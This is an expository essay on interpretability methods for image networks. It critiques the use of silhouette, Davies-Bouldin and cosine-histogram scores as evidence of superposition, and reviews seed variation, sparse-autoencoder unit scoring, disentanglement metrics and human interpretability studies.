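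Devkar reports that the active-learning network performed worse overall. A less accurate network often has more overlap between its classes, so the lower silhouette scores may reflect the same failure as the lower accuracy. In that case, they would not provide additional evidence about features.

It is hard to choose among these explanations because Devkar doesn't say which layer the scores come from or whether the images came from the training set or the test set, and doesn't report repeated runs or intervals. It is also unclear whether the silhouette scores were computed from the activation vectors or from the t-SNE coordinates.

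The source matters especially for Tiny ImageNet. Suppose we randomly assign 200 labels to a cloud of Gaussian noise, with 50 points per label. For most points, one of the 199 other classes happens to be closer than the point's own class. This gives a silhouette score of about −0.18 in two dimensions and about −0.01 in 512 dimensions, where all distances are nearly equal.

Scores of −0.348 and −0.399 are therefore easier to explain if they were computed from plotted coordinates, although classes with very unequal spreads could also produce them. Devkar reads the negative values as a sign that many points are in the wrong clusters, but the labels are the correct classes. Without a score for shuffled labels, we also cannot tell how much of the negative value is due to the number of classes.

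### How much two runs of the same network differ

Devkar's comparison appears to use one network per method and dataset. The initial weights and the order of the training images depend on a random seed, so two networks could differ even if they were trained with the same method.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initial weights, to measure how much the seed matters. All ten had accuracies between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent. For each network and layer, they computed the distance between activation vectors for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 test images. They then correlated these distances between networks and squared the correlation to get the shared variance.

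The networks were very similar in the first layer. By the last layer, they shared only 44 per cent of the variance when measured with correlation distance, and 74 per cent with Euclidean distance. In a second architecture, the shared variance fell to 71 per cent. Ten copies of AlexNet, an older and larger network, were trained on ImageNet. They shared 84 per cent of the variance in the penultimate layer and 62 per cent in another late layer.

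Changing the seed had about as much effect as training on entirely separate images of the same classes. This is a problem for a study like Devkar's, which attributes differences between two activation spaces to the choice of training images.

Most of the variation lay within the classes. The distances between class centres shared 88 per cent of their variance across networks, compared with 44 per cent for distances between single images. Mehrer and colleagues also computed a clustering index:

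CCI = (across − within) / (across + within)

"Across" is the mean distance between images of different classes, and "within" is the mean distance between images of the same class. In the four-point example, these are 5.74 and 2, which gives an index of 0.48. Over the network's layers, the index correlated at −0.92 with the variance shared between seeds. So the layers that separated classes best, which researchers usually choose for their scores, varied most from run to run.

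Separation scores may vary less, because an average over thousands of images can stay stable while the individual distances change. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the separation index hardly changed between random seeds. Devkar's silhouette difference of 0.023 on CIFAR-10 and the Davies-Bouldin difference of 0.009 could therefore both be larger than the variation between seeds, but only further runs of the same two networks could show whether they are.

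Pre-trained weights reduce the variation. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same sequence of images. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks diverge. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though their stability varied greatly between tasks.

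*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared two networks that had the same pre-training but learned to recognise birds from different seeds. The visual concepts extracted from them had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for networks with different pre-training. The seed therefore changed the concepts, but less than the pre-training did.

Models that perform similarly in training can also differ in ways that matter later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. The final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another. After further training on a new task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

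Yang and Park sorted the networks into four tiers by this accuracy. By their counts, two networks picked at random belong to different tiers 37 per cent of the time. The internal representation was at least part of the cause, because copying a good network's representation into a poor one raised the poor network's accuracy, while copying only the good network's outputs did not. They did not test image networks, so the size of the effect may be different there.

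*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) gives evidence that chance also affects how interpretable a vision network looks. The study examined vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute a vector for each. A common way to inspect such a network is to apply its final classifier to every patch and see where the correct class gets a high score. In some networks the patches showing the object score higher than the background, and in others they score lower. In controlled experiments, the task and the data changed the probability of each outcome but did not determine which one occurred. Two training runs with the same settings can therefore differ in whether this method highlights the object.

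Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from groups of them. Variation between seeds is also a baseline for judging other differences. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that, in early and middle layers, networks trained to estimate different spatial properties mostly did not differ much more than networks trained on the same task with different seeds.

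### A comparison that could have answered the question

A better experiment would add a control network that goes through the same ten loops as the active-learning network, but with randomly chosen batches. If both of these networks scored worse than the baseline, the staged training would be the likely cause. A difference between the two would be due to the sampling rule.

A test of the hypothesis about redundant features should stop training before the images run out, for example after five of the ten loops. The baseline would then train on a random half of the dataset. All three methods should use the same starting weights, learning rates and number of image presentations.

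*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a later study of staged training on CIFAR-10, shows one way to match the schedules. Its staged networks train for 70 epochs on part of the data and then 70 on all of it, while a comparison network trains on all the data in both stages.

For Tiny ImageNet, the networks should not start from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images come from ImageNet, so those weights already contain information from the images' labels. Hu and colleagues call this a "target leak".

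Each method needs several seeds, because with only one network per method, one of them has to come out ahead even if the training method makes no difference. If it made no difference, every way of dividing the networks' scores between the two methods would be equally likely. With three networks per method, there are 20 possible divisions, so the two groups would still separate completely by chance 2 times in 20. With five, this would happen 2 times in 252, or 0.8 per cent. A researcher should also decide in advance which score to test, since testing three scores on two datasets gives six chances to find a difference.

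Accuracy should be compared between groups too. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), networks with identical settings averaged 94.42 per cent on CIFAR-10, but some seeds exceeded 95 per cent without being better on new images in general. Two individual networks could therefore have the same test accuracy by luck. If the group averages differ, one can also score copies saved earlier in training, at points where the methods were equally accurate. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares not only accuracy but also the distributions of the networks' outputs before they are converted into decisions.

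The scores should be computed from the same test images, layer and pooling for every network. The layer's average activation vector should be subtracted before computing cosines. Mehrer and colleagues found that this made cosine and correlation distances somewhat more consistent between seeds. The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index should be computed both on the original activations and after dividing each channel by its standard deviation. If the two versions rank the training methods differently, the ranking depends on the scale of the channels and doesn't support a conclusion about features.

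The cosine histograms should show same-class and different-class pairs separately. For the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index, each network needs a baseline, which comes from shuffling the class labels a few hundred times and recomputing the score after each shuffle. The difference between the real score and the shuffled scores shows how much of the real score comes from the classes. This baseline would have been especially useful for Devkar's negative silhouettes on Tiny ImageNet.

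The choice of test images adds uncertainty that more seeds cannot remove. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each training method. In one brain area, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.002, but the interval for the difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004, mainly because of uncertainty from the choice of images.

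A bootstrap can estimate this uncertainty. Each round draws images at random with replacement from each class, up to the original sample size, and recomputes the scores. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the score differences between two methods form a confidence interval. Each round should use the same images for all networks, so that an unusually easy sample does not favour one of them.

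Repeating images raises the silhouette score, because copies of an image are at distance 0 from each other. With 100 images per class, this shrinks the average within-class distance by about 1 per cent, enough to raise a silhouette of 0.100 to 0.109. The shift largely cancels when similar networks are compared. Drawing smaller samples without repetition avoids the shift, but the interval then needs a correction for the sample size.

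A linear probe would show whether lower class separation means the layer has lost information. If a probe recognises the classes equally well in both groups of networks, the lower scores reflect a different arrangement or scale of the features. Probes for properties the training labels don't cover, such as an image's background, would test whether other features are still readable.

None of these steps measures superposition, so the experiment also needs a direct measure of it. One candidate is the number of effective features, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* derives from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The experiment would support Devkar's conclusion if this measure consistently showed more superposition after active learning than after random batches across seeds. If only the silhouette score differed,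 the study would have found only an effect on class separation.

Training networks with three methods and five seeds each on Devkar's two datasets would require 30 networks, which would be manageable. *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, Second Look Research's replication study of superposition and adversarial attacks, trained 80 vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with five seeds per condition.

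## Measures that examine features directly

Showing directly that features are disentangled requires knowing what the features are. Researchers know them from the start in artificial settings, but in a network trained on photographs another algorithm has to estimate them, so the result also depends on how good the estimate is.

### Networks whose features are known

The small networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature strengths into fewer neurons and then rebuild the list. The weights give each feature i a direction W_i in activation space. Three measures follow from these directions, where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1:

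feature norm = ‖W_i‖

interference = Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

dimensionality = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

A norm near 1 means that the network represents the feature, and a norm near 0 means that it does not. Interference is 0 if all other features are at right angles to this one. Dimensionality is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and 1/2 for each of two features that point in opposite directions.

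These measures can disagree with class separation even in a small example. Six pictures each contain one of the three colours from before, and that colour is the picture's class. Each colour appears once at strength 3 and once at strength 5. One layer gives each colour its own neuron, and the other places the colours 120 degrees apart in two neurons.

| | Three neurons | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
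| Interference per feature | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dimensionality per feature | 1 | 0.67 |
| Silhouette | 0.646 | 0.708 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| Mean cosine of all pairs | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The layer with superposition has the better silhouette score and Davies-Bouldin index, and the lower mean cosine. Its colours are 120 degrees apart instead of 90, so the classes are further from each other. The interference would matter only in pictures with several colours, and there are none. (The two-neuron layer needs negative activations, so this exact arrangement could not follow a ReLU.)

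Longon and colleagues used similar toy networks to study comparisons between networks. Their data had 64 features, each active 10 per cent of the time. They trained two networks from different random seeds at each of three sizes: 8, 16 and 32 neurons. They counted a feature as shared if the product of its norms in the two networks was at least 1. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5 across the shared features. The networks had learned many of the same features but mixed them differently in their neurons.

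Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network and compared the SAEs' units instead of the networks' neurons. The match between the two networks rose sharply when they had 16 or 32 neurons but fell when they had 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron networks had few features in common. They used SAEs with random weights as a control, because extra dimensions and sparsity alone could raise the match. Trained SAEs also raised the match in deep layers of ImageNet networks that differed only in their seed. A poor match between the neurons of two networks is therefore weak evidence that their features differ.

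### Metrics that need labelled factors

Researchers who study disentanglement often use pictures drawn by a program that varies properties such as shape, size and position independently. They call these properties factors. Since the program records every factor, they can check which neurons encode each one.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the two neurons that carry the most information about each factor:

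MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(first; v_k) − I(second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

K is the number of factors, H(v_k) is the uncertainty about factor k, and I is how much a neuron's activation reduces that uncertainty. "First" and "second" are the most and second most informative neurons for that factor. The MIG is 1 if, for each factor, one neuron determines its value and no other neuron carries information about it.

Eastwood and Williams published a set of three scores in the same year, now known as DCI. One trains a model to predict each factor from the neurons and records how important each neuron is for each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each neuron matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor depends on only one neuron. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. For neuron i, let P_ik be the share of its total importance that goes to factor k. Its disentanglement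 is then

D_i = 1 + Σ_k P_ik log_K P_ik

which is 1 if the neuron serves one factor and 0 if it serves all K equally. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important neurons.

The two hypothetical layers that encode "cat", "fur" and "indoors" show how these metrics relate to class separation. For DCI, a neuron's importance to a factor is the size of its weight in the exact linear formula for that factor.

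| | Shared design | Separate design |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, cats and dogs | 0.89 | −0.20 |
| MIG | 0.33 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.22 | 1 |

In the shared design, either of the first two neurons is enough to tell cats from dogs, so the gap for "cat" is 0. The first neuron also determines "fur", while the third gives half a bit of information about it, so the gap for "fur" is 0.5. The gap for "indoors" is also 0.5, and the average of the three is 0.33. Both metrics rank the two designs in the opposite order from the silhouette score.

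If the shared layer collapsed completely, so that every cat had the same activation vector, its silhouette score would rise to 1, but its MIG could not exceed 0.33 because the gaps for "fur" and "indoors" would both be 0.

Photographs rarely come with labels for all such factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem has no general solution without labels. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix every factor with every other and still have exactly the same distribution. For example, if x and y are independent standard normal factors, so are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and no one can tell from unlabelled data which pair is the original.

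A method must therefore assume something about the features. SAEs assume that few features are active at once and that their contributions add up. If x and y are rarely active together, most data points lie along two lines, which mark the original directions. The theorem does not rule out such methods, but their results depend on how well the assumption holds.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six published methods on seven datasets. The random seed and regularisation strength affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did. Differences in seed could make a run with a poor setting outscore a run with a good one, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Comparing two single networks is therefore risky even with a metric that measures the right thing.

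### Scoring the units of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE estimates the features of one layer in a network whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns each activation vector v into a list of unit activations, most of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each unit and rebuilds v as a weighted sum of the directions of the active units. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ × (sum of unit activations)

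where v̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ controls how sparse the activations are. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. The number of units divided by the number of neurons is called the expansion factor.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score each unit by how much the images that activate it resemble one another. They call this the MonoSemanticity score and compute it in three steps:

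- Pass a large set of images through a separate image encoder and compute the cosine similarity s_nm of every pair of images.
- Record the unit's activation for each image and rescale these activations to run from 0 to 1, which gives a_n for image n.
- Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations.

In a formula, with sums over all pairs of different images,

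MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for two pictures of parrots, 0.5 for a picture of a ruler, and 0 for everything else. The parrot pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the ruler picture. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2, or 0.5. If the unit did not respond to the ruler, the score would be 0.9.

If a unit responded equally to all images, every pair would get the same weight, and the formula would return the mean cosine of all pairs. An ordinary cosine-similarity histogram has the same defect because it pools all images and doesn't show which of them activate a given unit. Pach and colleagues' score also measures similarity in another network's space, so it doesn't depend on how compact the classes are in the layer under study.

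To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score in 82.8 per cent of cases, averaged over score differences from 0 to 0.9. For differences below 0.1, agreement was 56.6 per cent, close to guessing.

In five layers of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. When an SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons, its best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many units, the best scored 1.00, although a larger SAE is also more likely to contain one excellent unit. Comparing whole layers is more informative. With equal numbers of units and neurons, about 90 per cent of the SAE's units scored higher than the original neurons.

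Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. SAE units are zero for most images, but many transformer neurons have activations on both sides of zero. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve whose extremes lie 4 standard deviations from the mean, an average image gets a rescaled activation of 0.5, and the top 1 per cent of images average 0.83. Pairs within this top group carry about 0.03 per cent of the total weight, so the neuron would score near the overall mean even if all its top images showed parrots. The score of 0.01 therefore shows that the neurons are not selective over the whole set of images, but it is weak evidence about whether the images that activate them most share a theme.

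The coherence score, or C-Score, of Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoids this problem by using only the 100 images that activate a unit most. It takes each image's activation vector e_i from the network itself, at the position where the unit responds most strongly, and scales it to length 1. With w_i as the rescaled activation,

C = (‖Σ w_i e_i‖² − Σ w_i²) / ((Σ w_i)² − Σ w_i²)

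This is again a weighted mean of pairwise cosines. If all weights are 1, it is the mean of a cosine histogram for 100 selected images instead of all of them.

The C-Score uses the network's own activation space, so a large component common to all activation vectors would raise every unit's score. One can use it to compare several ways of dividing up one network's layer, but it is less suited to comparing two networks. The MonoSemanticity score makes comparisons between networks fairer because it uses the same outside encoder for both.

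Bağcı and colleagues applied the C-Score and two other measures to DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. In one of the other two, three AI models chose the more coherent of two image grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activated one unit. The other, SIM@1, describes each unit by one concept and tests how well that concept predicts the unit's activations on new images. The table shows six of the twelve sets of units.

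| Units | Rank by AI judges | C-Score (%) | SIM@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Simple SAE | 10 | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 7 | 52.1 | 30.2 |
| PCA | 5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 |
| DUNE | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 |

A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries of several sizes, and Semi-NMF is a form of matrix factorisation. The measures broadly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between the AI judges and the C-Score over all twelve sets. But the judges rank Semi-NMF first, while it is fifth by C-Score and seventh by SIM@1. The simple SAE has a lower C-Score than the original neurons, so training an SAE does not guarantee more coherent units.

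DUNE, the method Bağcı and colleagues propose, also provides a direct test of the link with class separation. For each neuron, it collects the strongest responses and groups them by which neurons in the previous layer caused them. It then splits the neuron into one subunit per group and divides the incoming weights among the subunits, so that their activations always add up to the original neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans might become three subunits.

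After the subunits are added together again, every activation vector is the same as before, apart from rounding. The layer's silhouette score, Davies-Bouldin index and cosine histogram must therefore also be the same, although the C-Score of the units rose from 36.2 to 64.9 per cent. The class scores describe the summed activations and contain no information about how well one can split them into parts. (Scores computed from the subunits themselves could differ, since these form a larger space.)

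Units can also be coherent simply because they match the training classes. After complete neural collapse, an SAE could give each class its own unit. Each unit would then respond to only one class, such as koalas or parrots, and have a high coherence score. Class separation and coherence would both be high, but neither would show how many features the layer had kept. Finding that out also requires testing whether the units predict properties that the training labels do not cover.

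### Cosines between dictionary directions

A cosine histogram can also show the similarities between directions in an SAE's decoder. Each direction represents a candidate feature, so a pair with a cosine near 0 interferes little, and a pair with a high cosine overlaps. This histogram is much closer to the toy-model measure of interference than one that compares images.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, used the mean of these cosines as evidence of disentanglement. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish healthy nerve cells from three groups with different mutations, using more than 100,000 microscope images of cells grown from healthy people and from patients with Parkinson's disease. They then trained SAEs of several sizes on a layer with 512 channels.

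| Directions | Sparsity penalty | Mean cosine | Variance not rebuilt | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0.160 | 0.34 | 89.24 |
| 1,024 | 800 | 0.104 | 0.73 | 88.48 |
| 2,048 | 800 | 0.089 | 0.53 | 89.63 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.099 | 0.24 | 89.52 |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 0.052 | 0.72 | 88.23 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 0.104 | 0.30 | 89.91 |

Park and colleagues use the smallest SAE as a stand-in for the original network. They do this because the axes of the network's 512 channels are always at right angles, so the mean cosine between them is 0 even if every channel is polysemantic.

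A low mean cosine is evidence of disentanglement only if the dictionary also reconstructs the activations well and its units are coherent. Park and colleagues interpret the generally lower cosines of the larger and sparser SAEs as a sign that these SAEs separate overlapping concepts. But the lowest value, 0.052, belongs to an SAE that fails to reconstruct 72 per cent of the variance and has the lowest probe accuracy in the table. Random directions in 512 dimensions would have an even lower mean cosine, about 0, although they describe no features.

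The mean can also hide overlap that a histogram would show. Suppose a dictionary contains 2,000 directions with a mean cosine of 0, plus an exact copy of each. Every direction has one duplicate among 3,999 others, which raises the mean by only 0.00025. In a histogram, the duplicates form a separate small bar at 1. A high cosine is not always a fault. The directions for two breeds of dog may overlap because the breeds share many visual properties. In the shared design of the cat example, all three feature directions have cosines of 0.5 with each other, yet a linear formula recovers every feature exactly.

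Park and colleagues' other evidence is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the data use. If p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal component,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is 10 when variance is spread equally over ten directions and 1 when it all lies in one direction. It rose steadily with the size of the SAE, even between 4,096 and 8,192 directions, where the mean cosine also rose, from 0.082 to 0.104. As Park and colleagues interpret these measures, the larger SAE is therefore more disentangled by effective rank but less disentangled by mean cosine.

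Like the silhouette score, effective rank does not change under rotation, but noise in unused directions raises it. In the four-point example, whitening raises the effective rank from 1.24 to 2 but makes the silhouette score much worse. With ten equally common classes, complete neural collapse gives a perfect silhouette score but an effective rank of only 9, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

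In a stronger part of the study, Park and colleagues tested a property that the network never had to predict: the share of dying cells in each image, estimated from a dye that the network had not seen. The accuracy of these estimates and the effective rank both dropped sharply from the second-to-last layer to the last, as one would expect if the last layer discards differences within the classes.

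For cells with one of the mutations, replacing the original activations with those of the largest SAE raised the share of explained variation in cell death from 0.288 to 0.345. Images with similar SAE activations also had more similar death rates. These results are better evidence than low cosines that the SAE makes within-class information easier to use. They do not show that each unit represents one feature, because the prediction combines many units. Repeating the test with a random-weight SAE of the same size, like the control Longon and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain comes from the added dimensions.

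### Tests with people

Interpretability also depends on whether people can understand what a unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this for ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine that hardly activate it, and two new images. Participants chose which new image belonged with the first nine. The choice is easy if those nine share an obvious pattern.

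The researchers selected 80 neurons from each network and paired each neuron with a dictionary direction. To find this direction, they took the 300 images that activate the neuron most, factorised the layer's activations for these images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the experiments that controlled for image subject.

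| Units | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Dictionary directions | 85.1 | 81.5 |

Single neurons in the two networks did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand, but dictionary directions were significantly easier to understand in ResNet-50. A study that tested only neurons would have missed this difference. In both networks, dictionary directions were also easier to understand in deeper layers, while single neurons showed no significant trend.

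Colin and colleagues attribute the change to greater superposition in ResNet-50. As evidence, they measured how closely each dictionary direction d aligns with a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and ‖d‖₂ is the ordinary length. The index is 1 if the direction lies along one neuron's axis and 0 if it spreads equally over all neurons. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

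Low alignment is consistent with superposition but does not prove it. In the shared design, the index is 0.43 even though there are no more features than neurons, because each feature direction spreads equally over two of the three neurons. The ResNet-50 result does show that the network's dictionary directions are more spread out across neurons, which is reason enough not to judge the network by its neurons alone.

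A later paper by the same lead author, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), reports a problem with the choice between two images. Participants repeated the task with the nine strongly activating images replaced by images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. They should have been right half of the time, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the wrong image using the nine images that do not activate the unit.

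An earlier study scored ResNet-50 at 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 at 80. Relative to these baselines, however, ViT-B/32 did better, at about 26 points above chance compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This also weakens the comparison of ResNet-50 with VGG16, because the task was similar and the scores differed by only 3.6 points. That experiment drew the non-activating images from the same or related categories to make elimination harder, but its designers consider this only partly successful.

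The 2026 study therefore used two tasks on six vision transformers. It trained an SAE on each network's last layer, with ten times as many units as the layer has neurons, and chose units that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. In the first task, participants studied the images that activated a unit most strongly, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. The score for each click compares the unit's response at that spot with its response in the rest of the image, and an average spot scores 50. In the second task, participants described the unit in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Agreement is the average similarity between people's descriptions of the same unit.

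| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are large general-purpose models about the same size as ViT-B, and all did worse than it on both tasks. DINOv2 had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement but the highest confidence, so people can feel they understand a unit when they don't. Performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a network was.

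Interpretability did correlate with two other properties, which were how concentrated a unit's response is within an image and how well a network's similarities between images match the broad categories that people use, such as animals and vehicles. The second result is the closest these studies come to supporting class separation as a sign of interpretability. It suggests that networks organised by broad categories may have units that people find easier to name.

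But the result comes from only six networks, and with so few, one unusual network can greatly change a correlation. Agreement with human similarity judgments is also different from the compactness of labelled classes, and finer agreement with human perception did not correlate with interpretability. The choice of images may also favour the supervised networks, because the units were those that mattered most for ImageNet classification, the kind of task these networks were trained to do.

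### What the measures depend on

Every SAE-based score depends on both the network and the particular SAE, whose size, sparsity and random seed all affect which units it finds. Bağcı and colleagues trained SAEs three times on the same data and matched the resulting directions. Even for an SAE designed to be stable, the average similarity between runs was 87 per cent, and it was lower for the other SAEs. A comparison of two networks should therefore use several SAEs for each, with the same settings, and report how much of the variance each SAE fails to reconstruct. If an SAE leaves out the features that are hardest to separate, its units may look better separated than the layer's features are.

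Coherence scores depend on how the image encoder represents similarity. A unit that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and awnings has a single clear theme, but it would score low with an encoder that groups images by object. Units that respond to one kind of object would score higher. This could make feature coherence look more closely related to class separation than it is. Repeating the measurement with a second encoder that was trained differently would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of encoder.

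Some features also need more than one direction. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, and a layer might represent it as a circle in a plane. An SAE could cover this circle with twelve directions, 30 degrees apart. Each unit would respond to a narrow range of hues, so counting units would give twelve features instead of one. The mean pairwise cosine of the twelve directions would be −0.09, which looks like almost no overlap, although each direction has a cosine of 0.87 with both of its neighbours.

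Metrics with labelled factors have the opposite problem, because they can give a low score to a feature that is well separated. If two neurons hold the two coordinates of the hue circle, they carry equal information about hue, so the MIG for hue is 0. Yet the layer represents hue separately from everything else, and a change within the plane of these two neurons would affect no other feature.
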